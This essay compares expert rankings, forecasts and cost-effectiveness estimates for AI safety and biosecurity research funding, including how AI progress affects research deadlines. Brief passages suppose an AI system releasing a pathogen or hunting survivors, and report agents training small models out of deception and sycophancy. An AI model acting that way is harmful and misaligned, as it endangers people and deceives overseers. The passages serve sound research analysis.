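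A higher response rate doesn't necessarily bring in a wider range of views. In late 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities ran a *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 of the 229 people it approached replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 goals, which is closer to a funder's decision than two scores multiplied together. But Rethink Priorities had selected people it thought knew about AI governance from a perspective concerned with the long-term future, so the answers are better evidence of what that community wanted than of what AI governance experts in general would choose.

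Commercial interests are a more direct problem. *AI Security Priorities* has twelve authors, three of whom work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, evaluation and auditing to AI companies and governments. Two of the three co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The paper discloses that several recommendations could expand the company's market, including those on auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications, which have the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores. A fourth author co-founded a start-up that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper also recommends more work on overseeing agents.

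RAND gave independent reviewers the full disclosure statement before they began checking the work. It asked them whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could systematically favour the authors' businesses, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. This is a better safeguard than disclosure alone. The ratings also came from both workshop participants and separate interviews, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interview protocol and the workshop. Reviewers also can't easily see which projects were left off the list. Auditing may still be a good priority, but a buyer should want to see it score well with a panel that Irregular did not help organise.

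### How well did a 2019 panel anticipate COVID-19?

The list of 80 questions on British biological security is a rare case that can be checked against later events. Participants chose the questions at a workshop on 17 July 2019, about five months before doctors in China identified the first cases of COVID-19. Kemp and colleagues published the list in January 2021.

The panel got the general problem right. It asked several questions, and a good answer to any of them would have helped in 2020: how to detect unusual outbreaks sooner, how people behave during outbreaks, how to mobilise health workers quickly enough, how to protect against unknown diseases, and how to make quarantine work and get people to comply.

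The panel's more specific questions were less useful. Four of the 18 questions on disease threats mention influenza, but none of the 80 questions mentions coronaviruses, although SARS had spread internationally in 2003. One of the four is about which changes in a bird flu virus's proteins would let it spread among people, and a complete answer would have been almost no help against COVID-19. None of the 80 mentions vaccines or masks, although one is about how to speed up investment in flexible, low-cost systems for making and distributing therapies.

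The panel wasn't trying to predict the next pandemic, and influenza remains a serious threat, so its ranking shouldn't be judged as a failed forecast. But it does show a trade-off: broad questions are hard to study but stay relevant when an unexpected disease emerges, while the value of narrow ones depends heavily on which disease it is. WHO's research on whole families of viruses is one way to reduce the risk of studying the wrong disease.

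Kemp and colleagues recognise that their method had no specific step for finding neglected questions that could matter a great deal. They suggest that future workshops appoint devil's advocates to challenge the prevailing view. A devil's advocate might have asked what the panel would regret if the next pandemic were not influenza. The panel also had no specialists in laboratory safety or antibiotic resistance, and participants drew further questions from their own contacts, so gaps in the original group could easily persist.

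The choice of borderline questions was also unstable. In the workshop's last session, participants replaced 11 of the 80 questions that had reached the top category. Kemp and colleagues are confident that a similarly diverse group would have produced similar results. That may be true of the broad themes, but only a second, independent panel could show how many of the same questions would be chosen again.

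### Looking for new issues

A horizon scan searches for developments that may become important but have not yet attracted much attention. Wintle and colleagues built several useful checks into theirs:

- Participants saw one example topic described at five levels of detail and had to aim for the middle, because very broad issues tend to score higher than specific ones.
- After the first scores, each issue on the shortlist went to two or three investigators, who generally weren't experts in it and hadn't proposed it.
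- Participants discussed the findings at a workshop, then scored the issues again in private, so that nobody had to disagree with a senior colleague in public.

Using investigators is a particularly good idea because they look for evidence before the second vote, whereas most surveys record what experts already think.

In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) used a similar method with 38 participants from 13 countries. They narrowed 83 issues to 20, but left the final list unranked to avoid exaggerating small differences in the scores. Instead, they grouped the issues by whether each was likely to matter within five years, in five to ten years or later. These three groups give a funder less guidance than a ranked list would, but they better reflect how much 38 people can know about the future of bioengineering.

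The two scans produced substantially different lists. Some difference was to be expected, because the field had moved on and scans are designed to favour new issues. The 2020 scan also had a more varied panel and a broader definition of bioengineering. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the difference came from developments in the field and how much from the choice of participants.

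Horizon scans have had some clear successes. The 2017 list included technologies that could be adapted quickly to new pandemics, and several COVID-19 vaccine candidates later used platforms developed for other diseases. In 2020, participants warned that machine learning could transform protein design within five years and make misuse easier. Redesigned proteins that got past DNA screening in 2025 showed that this warning was right.

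These examples are encouraging, but they don't give a success rate. Of the 20 issues in the earlier scan, the 2020 paper picks out four that had since developed and doesn't score the other 16. Some successes may also be partly self-fulfilling. Both papers note that similar exercises influenced funding for Antarctic research, and a topic funded because it is on a list will probably produce more results than one that isn't funded. A fair test would also follow the issues that narrowly missed the list.

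Scans score new issues higher, so an old problem should rank low even if it is very important. They can help a funder notice an issue early, but they don't show that a new issue deserves funding more than a familiar one.

### When does a panel agree?

Delphi studies are meant to bring experts' opinions closer together, so it matters how much agreement they require. In *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology, artificial intelligence*, Sabra, Frieß and colleagues (2026) consulted 13 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about biological weapons made with synthetic biology, which designs or redesigns living systems. The 12 who completed the surveys ranked raising awareness, education and training as the most effective way to improve global biosecurity, ahead of preparedness and early detection, and of vaccine platforms and stockpiles of protective equipment.

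The Delphi panel's ranking is almost the reverse of the priorities in Esvelt's agenda and Coefficient Giving's call, which concentrate on physical defences. The panel rated how effective each approach would be, whereas a funder has to consider what extra money would add.

The panel did not fully agree on training and awareness. For questions with a rating scale, Sabra and colleagues defined full consensus as at least 75% of the panel giving the same answer. Under their looser standards, "strong tendential consensus" means that at least 75% chose answers within two neighbouring points on the scale, and "weak tendential consensus" allows three. Awareness reached strong tendential consensus. Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, reached full consensus, although the experts ranked it as less effective than awareness.

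The weak standard is too easy to meet. If twelve people chose at random on a five-point scale, at least nine of them would fall within some group of three neighbouring points (the weak standard) about half the time, but within two neighbouring points (the strong standard) only about 6% of the time. Meeting the strong standard is therefore evidence of some shared view, while meeting the weak one is very little evidence. This affects the panel's top priority, raising awareness, because the panel never agreed on how to do it. The leading suggestion, offering incentives, had only weak tendential consensus.

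Awareness campaigns may also have little effect. Kemp and colleagues note in their 80 questions that telling people about a risk does little to change their behaviour, and they include the question of which methods do work. Before paying for training across a scientific community, a funder should test a few programmes and measure whether laboratories handle dangerous work differently afterwards.

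The panel's first choice, training scientists to recognise the dangers of their research, also doesn't fit its view of the threats very well. The experts were most concerned about naturally occurring outbreaks and least concerned about the deliberate release of genetically modified pathogens, but this training would do more to prevent accidents and misuse than natural outbreaks. The study's main question was how to prevent engineered weapons, and that may have influenced which measures the experts considered.

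Sabra and colleagues describe the four parts of their final proposal (awareness, training and monitoring, flexible governance, and stronger treaties) as interdependent and equally important, so they don't treat the ranking as an order of importance. People who cite the study as evidence that awareness should come first are claiming more than Sabra and colleagues do. Their caution is sensible because the study had 12 respondents from three neighbouring countries.

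### What grant reviewers can predict

Research funders have far more experience scoring proposals than people in AI safety or biosecurity have ranking topics. The funders' results suggest that reviewers often disagree and that scores only weakly predict which projects succeed.

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health. They had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written comments. The outcome of a review appeared to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. Reviewers also didn't agree on how many strengths or weaknesses should correspond to a given score.

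All 25 applications had already won funding, some of them after revision, so the reviewers had to distinguish between fairly good proposals. They might have agreed more if some of the applications had been poor. A funder choosing between the top ten topics in a survey faces a similar problem, because the weak topics have already been ruled out.

Reviewers' scores partly predict later results. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants that the same American agency awarded between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The relationship held after they allowed for the researchers' previous records and institutions, so reviewers weren't simply rewarding well-known researchers.

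Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reexamined 102,740 of these grants, all with scores in the best 20%, and found that the scores were a poor guide to which projects would be most productive. The two results are compatible because reviewers can have some ability to tell better proposals from worse ones across a wide range and still be unable to rank the best. But when an agency can fund only about one application in ten, most of its hard decisions are about the best proposals.

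This evidence doesn't transfer perfectly to research topics. Topics may differ much more in value than grant proposals do, which should make the worst ones easier to spot. But topics are harder to rank in other ways, because a grant reviewer can examine a particular team, method and budget, while someone rating "monitoring AI agents" has to imagine them. Citations are also a poor measure of whether research prevented harm, because a study that leads a company to fix a dangerous flaw may have few citations or never be published.

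For AI safety and biosecurity, the nearest equivalent to Li and Agha's study would compare the results of similarly funded projects on topics with high and low promise scores. If funders follow the rankings closely, there will be too few projects on low-scoring topics to tell whether the experts were right.

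## How do biosecurity and AI research compare?

None of these expert rankings puts biosecurity and AI research on one list, so a funder who could support either must compare them another way. Most comparisons start with forecasts of disaster. Forecasters rate AI as the greater danger, but their estimates of the risk from AI range from about a fifth higher than biological risk to three times as high, depending on who makes the forecast and whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. The evidence that specific measures would work is better for biosecurity than for AI. Which field looks more neglected depends mostly on whose spending one counts.

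### How large are the risks?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts or superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-range predictions. They forecast a range of disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000.

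| Forecasters | Outcome | From disease | From AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | 1.8% | 2.13% |
| Tournament experts | Extinction by 2100 | 1.01% | About 3% |
| Toby Ord, a philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 3.3% | 10% |

Ord's figures come from his book *The Precipice* (2020) and include disasters that leave survivors but permanently ruin humanity's prospects. The experts' 1.01% comes from Williams, who wrote up the tournament's biological results with the institute. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the tournament's 3% figure for extinction from AI. That figure must be the experts', because it is higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophes of every kind.

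Every group of participants, including the biological experts, thought pathogens less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The biological experts' agreement is some evidence for this ranking, since specialists might be expected to rate the risks in their own field highly.

The superforecasters and experts agreed much less about the size of the risks. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from disease at 0.012%, while the biological experts put it at 1.01%, about 84 times higher. The gap was smaller for AI catastrophe, which AI experts put at 12%. Only seven biological experts answered the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts through networks concerned with existential risk, so 1.01% is a poor guide to what the whole profession thinks. The organisers also kept the questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament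 because written explanations might have created information hazards, so participants never debated those forecasts as they did the ones about AI.

Oddly, the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams suggests that one group may not be connecting its overall estimate to its estimates of the routes. Alternatively, the experts may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen itself.

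The results so far don't settle which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that now have answers, and finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. People's accuracy also had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risk. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, while experts gave 24.6%. This is a reason to be a little suspicious of the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, although faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is more dangerous.

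More discussion doesn't necessarily close such gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them look for the questions whose answers were most likely to change their minds by 2030. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the estimates of a 1.0–3.3% chance of existential catastrophe from biology are too high. In his series *Exaggerating the risks*, he complains that he has struggled to get people who hold such views to say exactly what the threat is. The complaint is fair, but worries about information hazards make it difficult to answer in public.

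Part of the biological risk can be estimated with more confidence than AI risk because forecasters can start from a record of past disasters, which AI lacks. The tournament's teams looked at how often a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, and their most common estimate was a yearly chance of 0.3–0.35%. If that rate continued, the chance of another such event by 2100 would be 20–24%. Most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better surveillance.

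### What does a 21% chance of catastrophe mean?

Saeri and colleagues' own study produced much higher figures. They ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, who assessed 24 risks from AI. For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years. Assuming companies and governments added no further safeguards, participants gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks an average 21.0% chance of doing catastrophic harm.

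That looks far worse than the tournament's forecasts, which cover most of a century. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy, whereas the tournament required about 800 million deaths. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy three times the Delphi study's financial threshold in a single year. The study's organisers originally set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the harms already exceeded it.

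The category is also very broad. It covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, so a cyberattack on banks that killed no one could qualify. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic.

The order near the top is uncertain too. The 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, which includes the averages for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%), concentration of power (18.0%) and competitive races (16.6%). The interval also doesn't account for any mistake that most of the experts share. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than most, and that participants rated only their own areas of expertise.

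In the study's second scenario, companies and governments make "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. The estimated chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks then falls to 12%, and the chance from competitive races falls from 17% to 7%. These falls are hard to interpret as evidence of tractability because the organisers didn't specify the efforts, so each expert could imagine different policies. Saeri and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the largest falls reflect easier problems or higher starting points. They didn't ask the experts which measures work or what those measures cost, so the study provides little evidence about solutions. It also covers only risks from AI and leaves out natural pandemics, so it can't be used to rank biosecurity as a whole against AI safety.

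### How much would safeguards help?

Forecasters have estimated how much particular safeguards would reduce AI-enabled biological risk. In the 2025 study behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, either by accident or in an attack.

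| Situation | Experts' median chance for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems on a written test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row describes a scenario in which AI companies keep their models' weights private and protect the models against jailbreaking (tricks that get round a model's refusals). The experts estimated that these safeguards and DNA screening together would remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added to the risk. Few forecasts in either field link specific policies to a reduction in risk this directly.

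The forecasts' yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, even though it covers epidemics with a tenth as many deaths as the Delphi study's threshold. Unless the Delphi panel was far more pessimistic about disease than the forecasters, most of the study's 21% must come from cyberattacks and other weapons.

These answers are hard to rely on, though. Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken literally, implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%. Yet when Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed another 77 forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was still 0.3%. The new group may have thought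 the test mattered less. Or people may be bad at predicting how much a result would change their minds, in which case the estimated benefit of the safeguards is doubtful as well.

Parry and colleagues resurveyed 65 of these forecasters after the novice laboratory trial had found no significant benefit from AI. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The forecasters said the median would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. Individual estimates in the first survey had differed far more than these shifts in the median, with the middle half running from 0.005% to 1%. That range became much narrower after the trial, so the study may have been more useful for reducing disagreement than for changing the median.

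Nobody has produced comparable estimates for loss of control of AI. The Delphi panel thought that pragmatic efforts would lower the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9%, but it is unclear what those efforts would be. O'Brien and colleagues' tractability scores don't measure how much risk the expected progress would remove. The evidence on tractability therefore favours biosecurity, mainly because its measures are easier to specify. This doesn't show that AI safety research achieves less per dollar, but there is little evidence that it achieves more.

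### What does a year of life cost?

The best-known attempt to calculate what biosecurity achieves for its cost is by Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They consider a programme that would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to international standards and maintain them for a century, at a cost of about $250 billion. Their formula is:

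Cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

C is the cost, N is the number of such events expected in a century, L is the number of life-years each would destroy, and R is the share of the risk that the programme removes. For ordinary biological attacks they assume R is 20%. For extinction they assume only 1%, because someone trying to kill everybody would probably design the pathogen to defeat medical defences. They also assume that humanity would otherwise survive for another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time, so extinction would destroy roughly 10¹⁶ life-years.

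They estimate the chance of extinction in three ways.

| Model | Method | Chance per century | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survey of people at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risks | 0.05–2% | $0.13–5 |
| 2 | Chance that research on dangerous pathogens starts a pandemic, multiplied by a 1 in 10,000 chance that it ends in extinction | 0.00016–0.008% | $31–1,600 |
| 3 | Pattern of deaths in past attacks and wars, extended to much larger ones | 0.005–0.014% | $18–50 |

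The third model relies on the finding that chemical or biological terrorist attacks that kill ten times as many people are only about three times rarer. If this pattern holds for attacks of any size, about 14 in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of those that kill more than 5 billion people lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. But no such attack has come anywhere near that size, so the calculation extends the pattern far beyond the evidence.

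The estimates of risk differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe them as rough guesses. Even so, preventing extinction looks far cheaper per life-year in every version of the calculation than the $250,000 to $2.5 million it costs to prevent a disaster that kills 10,000 to 100,000 people. They conclude that society should invest more in preventing the worst cases, starting with research on how likely those cases are.

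Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this kind greatly overstate the benefits. He identifies three mistakes:

- They treat a reduction in risk as if it protected humanity for its whole future. A programme that lasts a century reduces the risk for a century.
- They ignore other dangers. People saved from a pandemic may still die out later for another reason.
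- They neglect how the size of the population changes over time.

The first two make an enormous difference. If humanity faces a 20% chance of extinction every century, it can expect to last about five more centuries. Surviving this century would then save about 5 trillion life-years, which is 2,000 times fewer than 10¹⁶. The table applies this reasoning to Model 3 and adds Millett and Snyder-Beattie's own results for governments that discount future benefits, counting them for less the later they arrive.

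| How future lives count | Cost per life-year in Model 3 |
|---|---|
| Equally, if humanity would otherwise last over a million years | $18–50 |
| Equally, with a 1% chance of extinction every century | $1,800–5,000 |
| Equally, with a 20% chance of extinction every century | $36,000–100,000 |
| Discounted by 1% a year | $110,000–310,000 |
| Discounted by 5% a year | $190,000–500,000 |

Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that rich countries usually consider it reasonable to spend up to $100,000 per healthy year of life. The programme's cost is well below that threshold in the first two rows, just below it in the third and above it in the last two.

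Supporters of the original calculation can reply that the danger may be temporary. If there is a 10% chance that the risk falls almost to zero after this century, the expected benefit is at least a tenth of the original figure, and a life-year costs no more than $180–500. This is a good answer to Thorstad's arithmetic, but the whole case then depends on the 10% estimate, for which nobody has much evidence.

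The argument over the distant future also distracts from a simpler case for biosecurity. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's cost estimates cover disasters with up to 100,000 deaths and extinction, but nothing in between. The tournament's superforecasters, who thought extinction from disease very unlikely, still gave a 1.8% chance that disease would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, or 40 billion life-years at 50 years each. If the $250 billion programme removed 20% of that risk, it would save a life-year for about $1,700, and if it removed only 1%, for about $35,000. Both figures are below the $100,000 benchmark before any discounting, and neither counts anyone born after the disaster. A government that cares mainly about its present citizens should find this case more persuasive than any estimate involving 10¹⁶ life-years.

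### Who already pays?

Neither field has an agreed total for current spending, and the available figures for biosecurity measure very different things.

| What counts as biosecurity | Yearly spending | Increase from an extra $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants | Over $100 million (expected in 2026) | Up to 10% |
| American health-security programmes | Almost $13 billion (projected for 2017) | 0.08% |
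| Global health as a whole | About $300 billion | 0.003% |

By the first count, biosecurity is a small field in which a new donor could make a visible difference, but by the last it is one of the most crowded problems in the world. Both counts are too extreme, because a hospital that treats ordinary flu would also help in an engineered pandemic, though perhaps not much. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that better health systems are a twentieth as effective against extinction as against ordinary attacks. Counting the $13 billion of health-security money at a twentieth of its value gives $650 million, which is probably a fairer measure of effort against the worst cases.

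Parts of a well-funded field can still be tiny. In 2017 the unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million.

AI safety is even harder to measure because so much of the work takes place inside companies and also improves their products. Leaving out just the research on human feedback and robustness would remove just over half of the company papers that Delaney and colleagues counted. If the count instead included everything companies do to make their models reliable, AI safety would no longer look neglected.

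Even without spending totals, a funder can work out what ratio of spending would change the ranking. If returns are logarithmic and both fields are equally tractable, the value of the next dollar is proportional to the size of the risk divided by current spending. AI safety should then get the next dollar until its funding is about 1.2 times that of biosecurity on the superforecasters' figures for catastrophe, or about three times on the experts' figures for extinction. If a funder counts the full $13 billion of health-security spending as biosecurity, AI safety is almost certainly below both thresholds. If only work aimed at the worst cases counts, either field could rank higher. It is easy to count all public health spending for biosecurity but only specialist research for AI safety, which makes AI safety look more neglected than it is.

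### Catastrophe, extinction and future people

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. If only people alive today count, the second outcome is almost as bad as the third. But he argued that if all future generations count equally, the difference between the second and third is larger than the difference between the first and second, because only extinction prevents those generations from existing.

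The choice between these views strongly affects how the two fields rank. Someone who gives most weight to people alive today should look at the chance of catastrophe. The superforecasters put that chance only a fifth higher for AI than for disease, a difference much smaller than the likely error in either forecast. Biosecurity could then reasonably rank first because it has better evidence on tractability. The experts' 12% estimate for AI catastrophe would instead favor putting AI research first.

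For someone who gives future generations equal weight, the risk that matters most is extinction, where AI has a clearer lead. A disease is unlikely to kill everybody because, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie explain, it would have to reach remote communities, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every countermeasure. Some Native American peoples lost more than 90% of their population to European diseases, and the Western Abenaki lost 98%, but even there some people survived. The superforecasters' medians imply that only about one in 150 disease catastrophes would end in extinction, while the experts' figures for AI imply that about one in four AI catastrophes would. These ratios come from different groups, so the true contrast could be larger or smaller, but a contrast is plausible because a hostile AI system, unlike a virus, might look for survivors.

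AI could also ruin the future without killing everyone, for example by helping to make a dictatorship permanent. Ord counts such outcomes as existential catastrophes, but the tournament's definition of extinction excludes them.

Thorstad's point about other dangers implies that, for anyone counting future people, the risk from AI makes biosecurity less valuable, and biological risk makes work on AI risk less valuable. A one-time 10% risk from AI reduces the value of preventing extinction from disease by about a tenth. If the same risk returned every century, that value would be about a thousand times smaller than under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's assumption. People who think AI is extremely dangerous therefore can't also rely on the usual long-term case for biosecurity, unless they expect the danger from AI to pass.

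Giving weight to the future doesn't always favour preventing extinction. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* discusses an argument by Alexandrie and Eden that preventing some other shocks to the population can be exactly as valuable in the long run. They accept that preventing extinction may be as valuable as its supporters claim, but deny that this makes it the best use of money. If they are right, a funder can care a great deal about future generations and still prioritise pandemics that most people would survive.

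### Work that belongs to both fields

An AI-assisted biological attack is a failure of both AI safety and biosecurity, so people in both fields include it when they describe the size of their problem. Saeri and colleagues note a similar overlap within their own list, where an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Those two categories had the highest chances of catastrophe, and adding their chances together would count some of the same disasters twice.

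Which field ranks first can depend on which one is assigned the risks they share. The superforecasters' 1.8% for disease consists of about 1.0% for natural pathogens and 0.8% for engineered ones. In the extreme case, AI would play a part in every engineered catastrophe, and the forecasters would have included all of these in their 2.13% for AI as well.

| Where AI-assisted engineered pathogens count | Disease | AI |
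|---|---|---|
| In both fields | 1.8% | 2.13% |
| Only in AI safety | 1.0% | 2.13% |
| Only in biosecurity | 1.8% | 1.33% |

The total risk is 3.13% in both the second and third rows, but AI is twice as dangerous as disease in the second and less dangerous than disease in the third. The first row adds up to 3.93%, which is too high. The true overlap is probably smaller, since people could engineer a pathogen without AI.

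Benefits can also be counted twice. In the 2025 forecasting study, DNA screening and safeguards on AI models together lowered the yearly risk of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. Crediting each field with the whole reduction would give a total of 1.7 points, more than the 1.25% risk before these measures. Counting spending twice has the opposite effect, because it makes both fields look less neglected. An AI company's spending on biological safeguards should count toward only one field's total.

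The simplest solution is to treat AI-enabled biological misuse as a third item, with its own risk and budget. On the extreme assumption above, the risk would then be 1.0% from natural disease, 0.8% from AI-enabled biological misuse and 1.33% from all other AI risks. AI-enabled biological misuse is the smallest of the three, but it has the most specific evidence that safeguards would help. A grant for this work should get credit only for the risk it removes beyond what the other field's current work removes.

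## How should expected AI progress change the order?

The comparisons so far mostly treat an answer as equally useful whenever it arrives. But a study of how to write a law gives little help to a government that has already passed one, and AI progress may bring many decisions forward. The timing argument has four steps:

1. A research question serves some decision, such as what a DNA screening law should require or whether a company should release a model.
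2. Someone will make that decision by some date, which is the question's deadline, even if nobody knows the date yet.
3. The research has a lead time, which includes recruiting people, doing the work and getting the result to whoever will use it.
4. If the lead time runs past the deadline, the answer loses most of its value. A funder should therefore multiply the value of an answer by the chance that it arrives in time.

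Faster AI progress can bring a research agenda's deadline closer, but it can also shorten the agenda's lead time if AI systems do some of the work. An agenda loses value when its deadline gets closer by more than its lead time shrinks.

### A five-year programme and a one-year programme

In an invented example, two research programmes cost the same and are meant to inform the same decision. One takes five years and would do 100 units of good if it finished before the decision. The other takes one year and would do 50. Neither would do any good if it finished late. The decision will come either in the second or third year or after the fifth.

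| Expected good | 30% chance of a decision within three years | 70% chance of a decision within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year programme | 70 | 30 |
| One-year programme | 50 | 50 |

The five-year programme ranks higher at 30%, the two programmes tie at 50%, and the one-year programme ranks higher at 70%. Two funders who agree on how valuable both programmes are can therefore rank them in opposite orders because they disagree about when AI progress will happen.

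The example leaves out decisions in the fourth and fifth years. If half of the decisions that don't come early fall in those years, the five-year programme is worth only 35 units at the 30% chance of an early decision, so it loses in that case too. The ranking depends on the chance that the decision comes before the programme delivers, so assessing a five-year programme requires a forecast that covers all five years, not just the next three.

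A funder can sometimes keep the long programme by having it publish some results early. If it published results worth 30 units by the end of its first year, it would be worth 51 units at the 70% chance, slightly more than the short programme. Late answers also keep some value when officials can revise a decision, as American officials did a year after issuing their first chip rules.

### How soon might the deadlines come?

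OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A programme that starts in January 2027 would have 14 months before that date. The date is OpenAI's own target, not an independent forecast, but a funder who ignores it is assuming that OpenAI will miss it.

The AI Futures Project models how quickly AI could automate its own development. The group thinks researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

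In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American policy group, see evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They find it less clear how much such automation would speed up AI capabilities or how severe the risks would be.

| Source | Expectation | Research it favours |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher by March 2028 | Monitoring and control methods that can work within about a year |
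| Shah and colleagues | Powerful AI plausibly by 2030 | Safeguards that developers can add to current training methods |
| AI Futures Project | Alignment will need more time than companies are likely to allow | Ways to slow AI development and check that companies comply |
| Institute for Progress | Automation is plausible, but its effects are uncertain | Measures that cost little or help even if the danger proves small |

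None of these sources predicts when a particular legislature or company will decide, which is the date a funder most needs. They are more useful for checking whether a plan depends on slow progress.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI.

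A speed-up of this size could make long programmes finish too late. If a dangerous capability was six years away at the old pace, it would be 4.6 years away at 1.3 times that pace, three years at twice the pace and two years at three times. A five-year programme would be in time at the old pace but too late in all three faster cases.

But the lower estimates would leave more time. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. At 1.1 times, the five-year programme would still finish about five months early. The calculation also assumes that the speed-up lasts and applies to the capability in question, but METR's evidence mostly concerns tasks with clear answers.

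Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR saw no sign of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in that conclusion.

AI has sometimes progressed faster than forecasters expected, for example in matching top virologists on a written test. When a deadline depends on what AI can do in a test, a funder should therefore allow for it coming earlier than forecast. Forecast dates for laws and treaties don't need the same adjustment, because faster AI progress doesn't make a parliament vote sooner.

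### Leaving research to future AI systems

If AI will soon do some research faster and more cheaply than people, a funder might do better to save the money for later. Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers is good evidence for this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong).

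Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked the score, and repeated this for up to 48 hours. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was uneven because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points.

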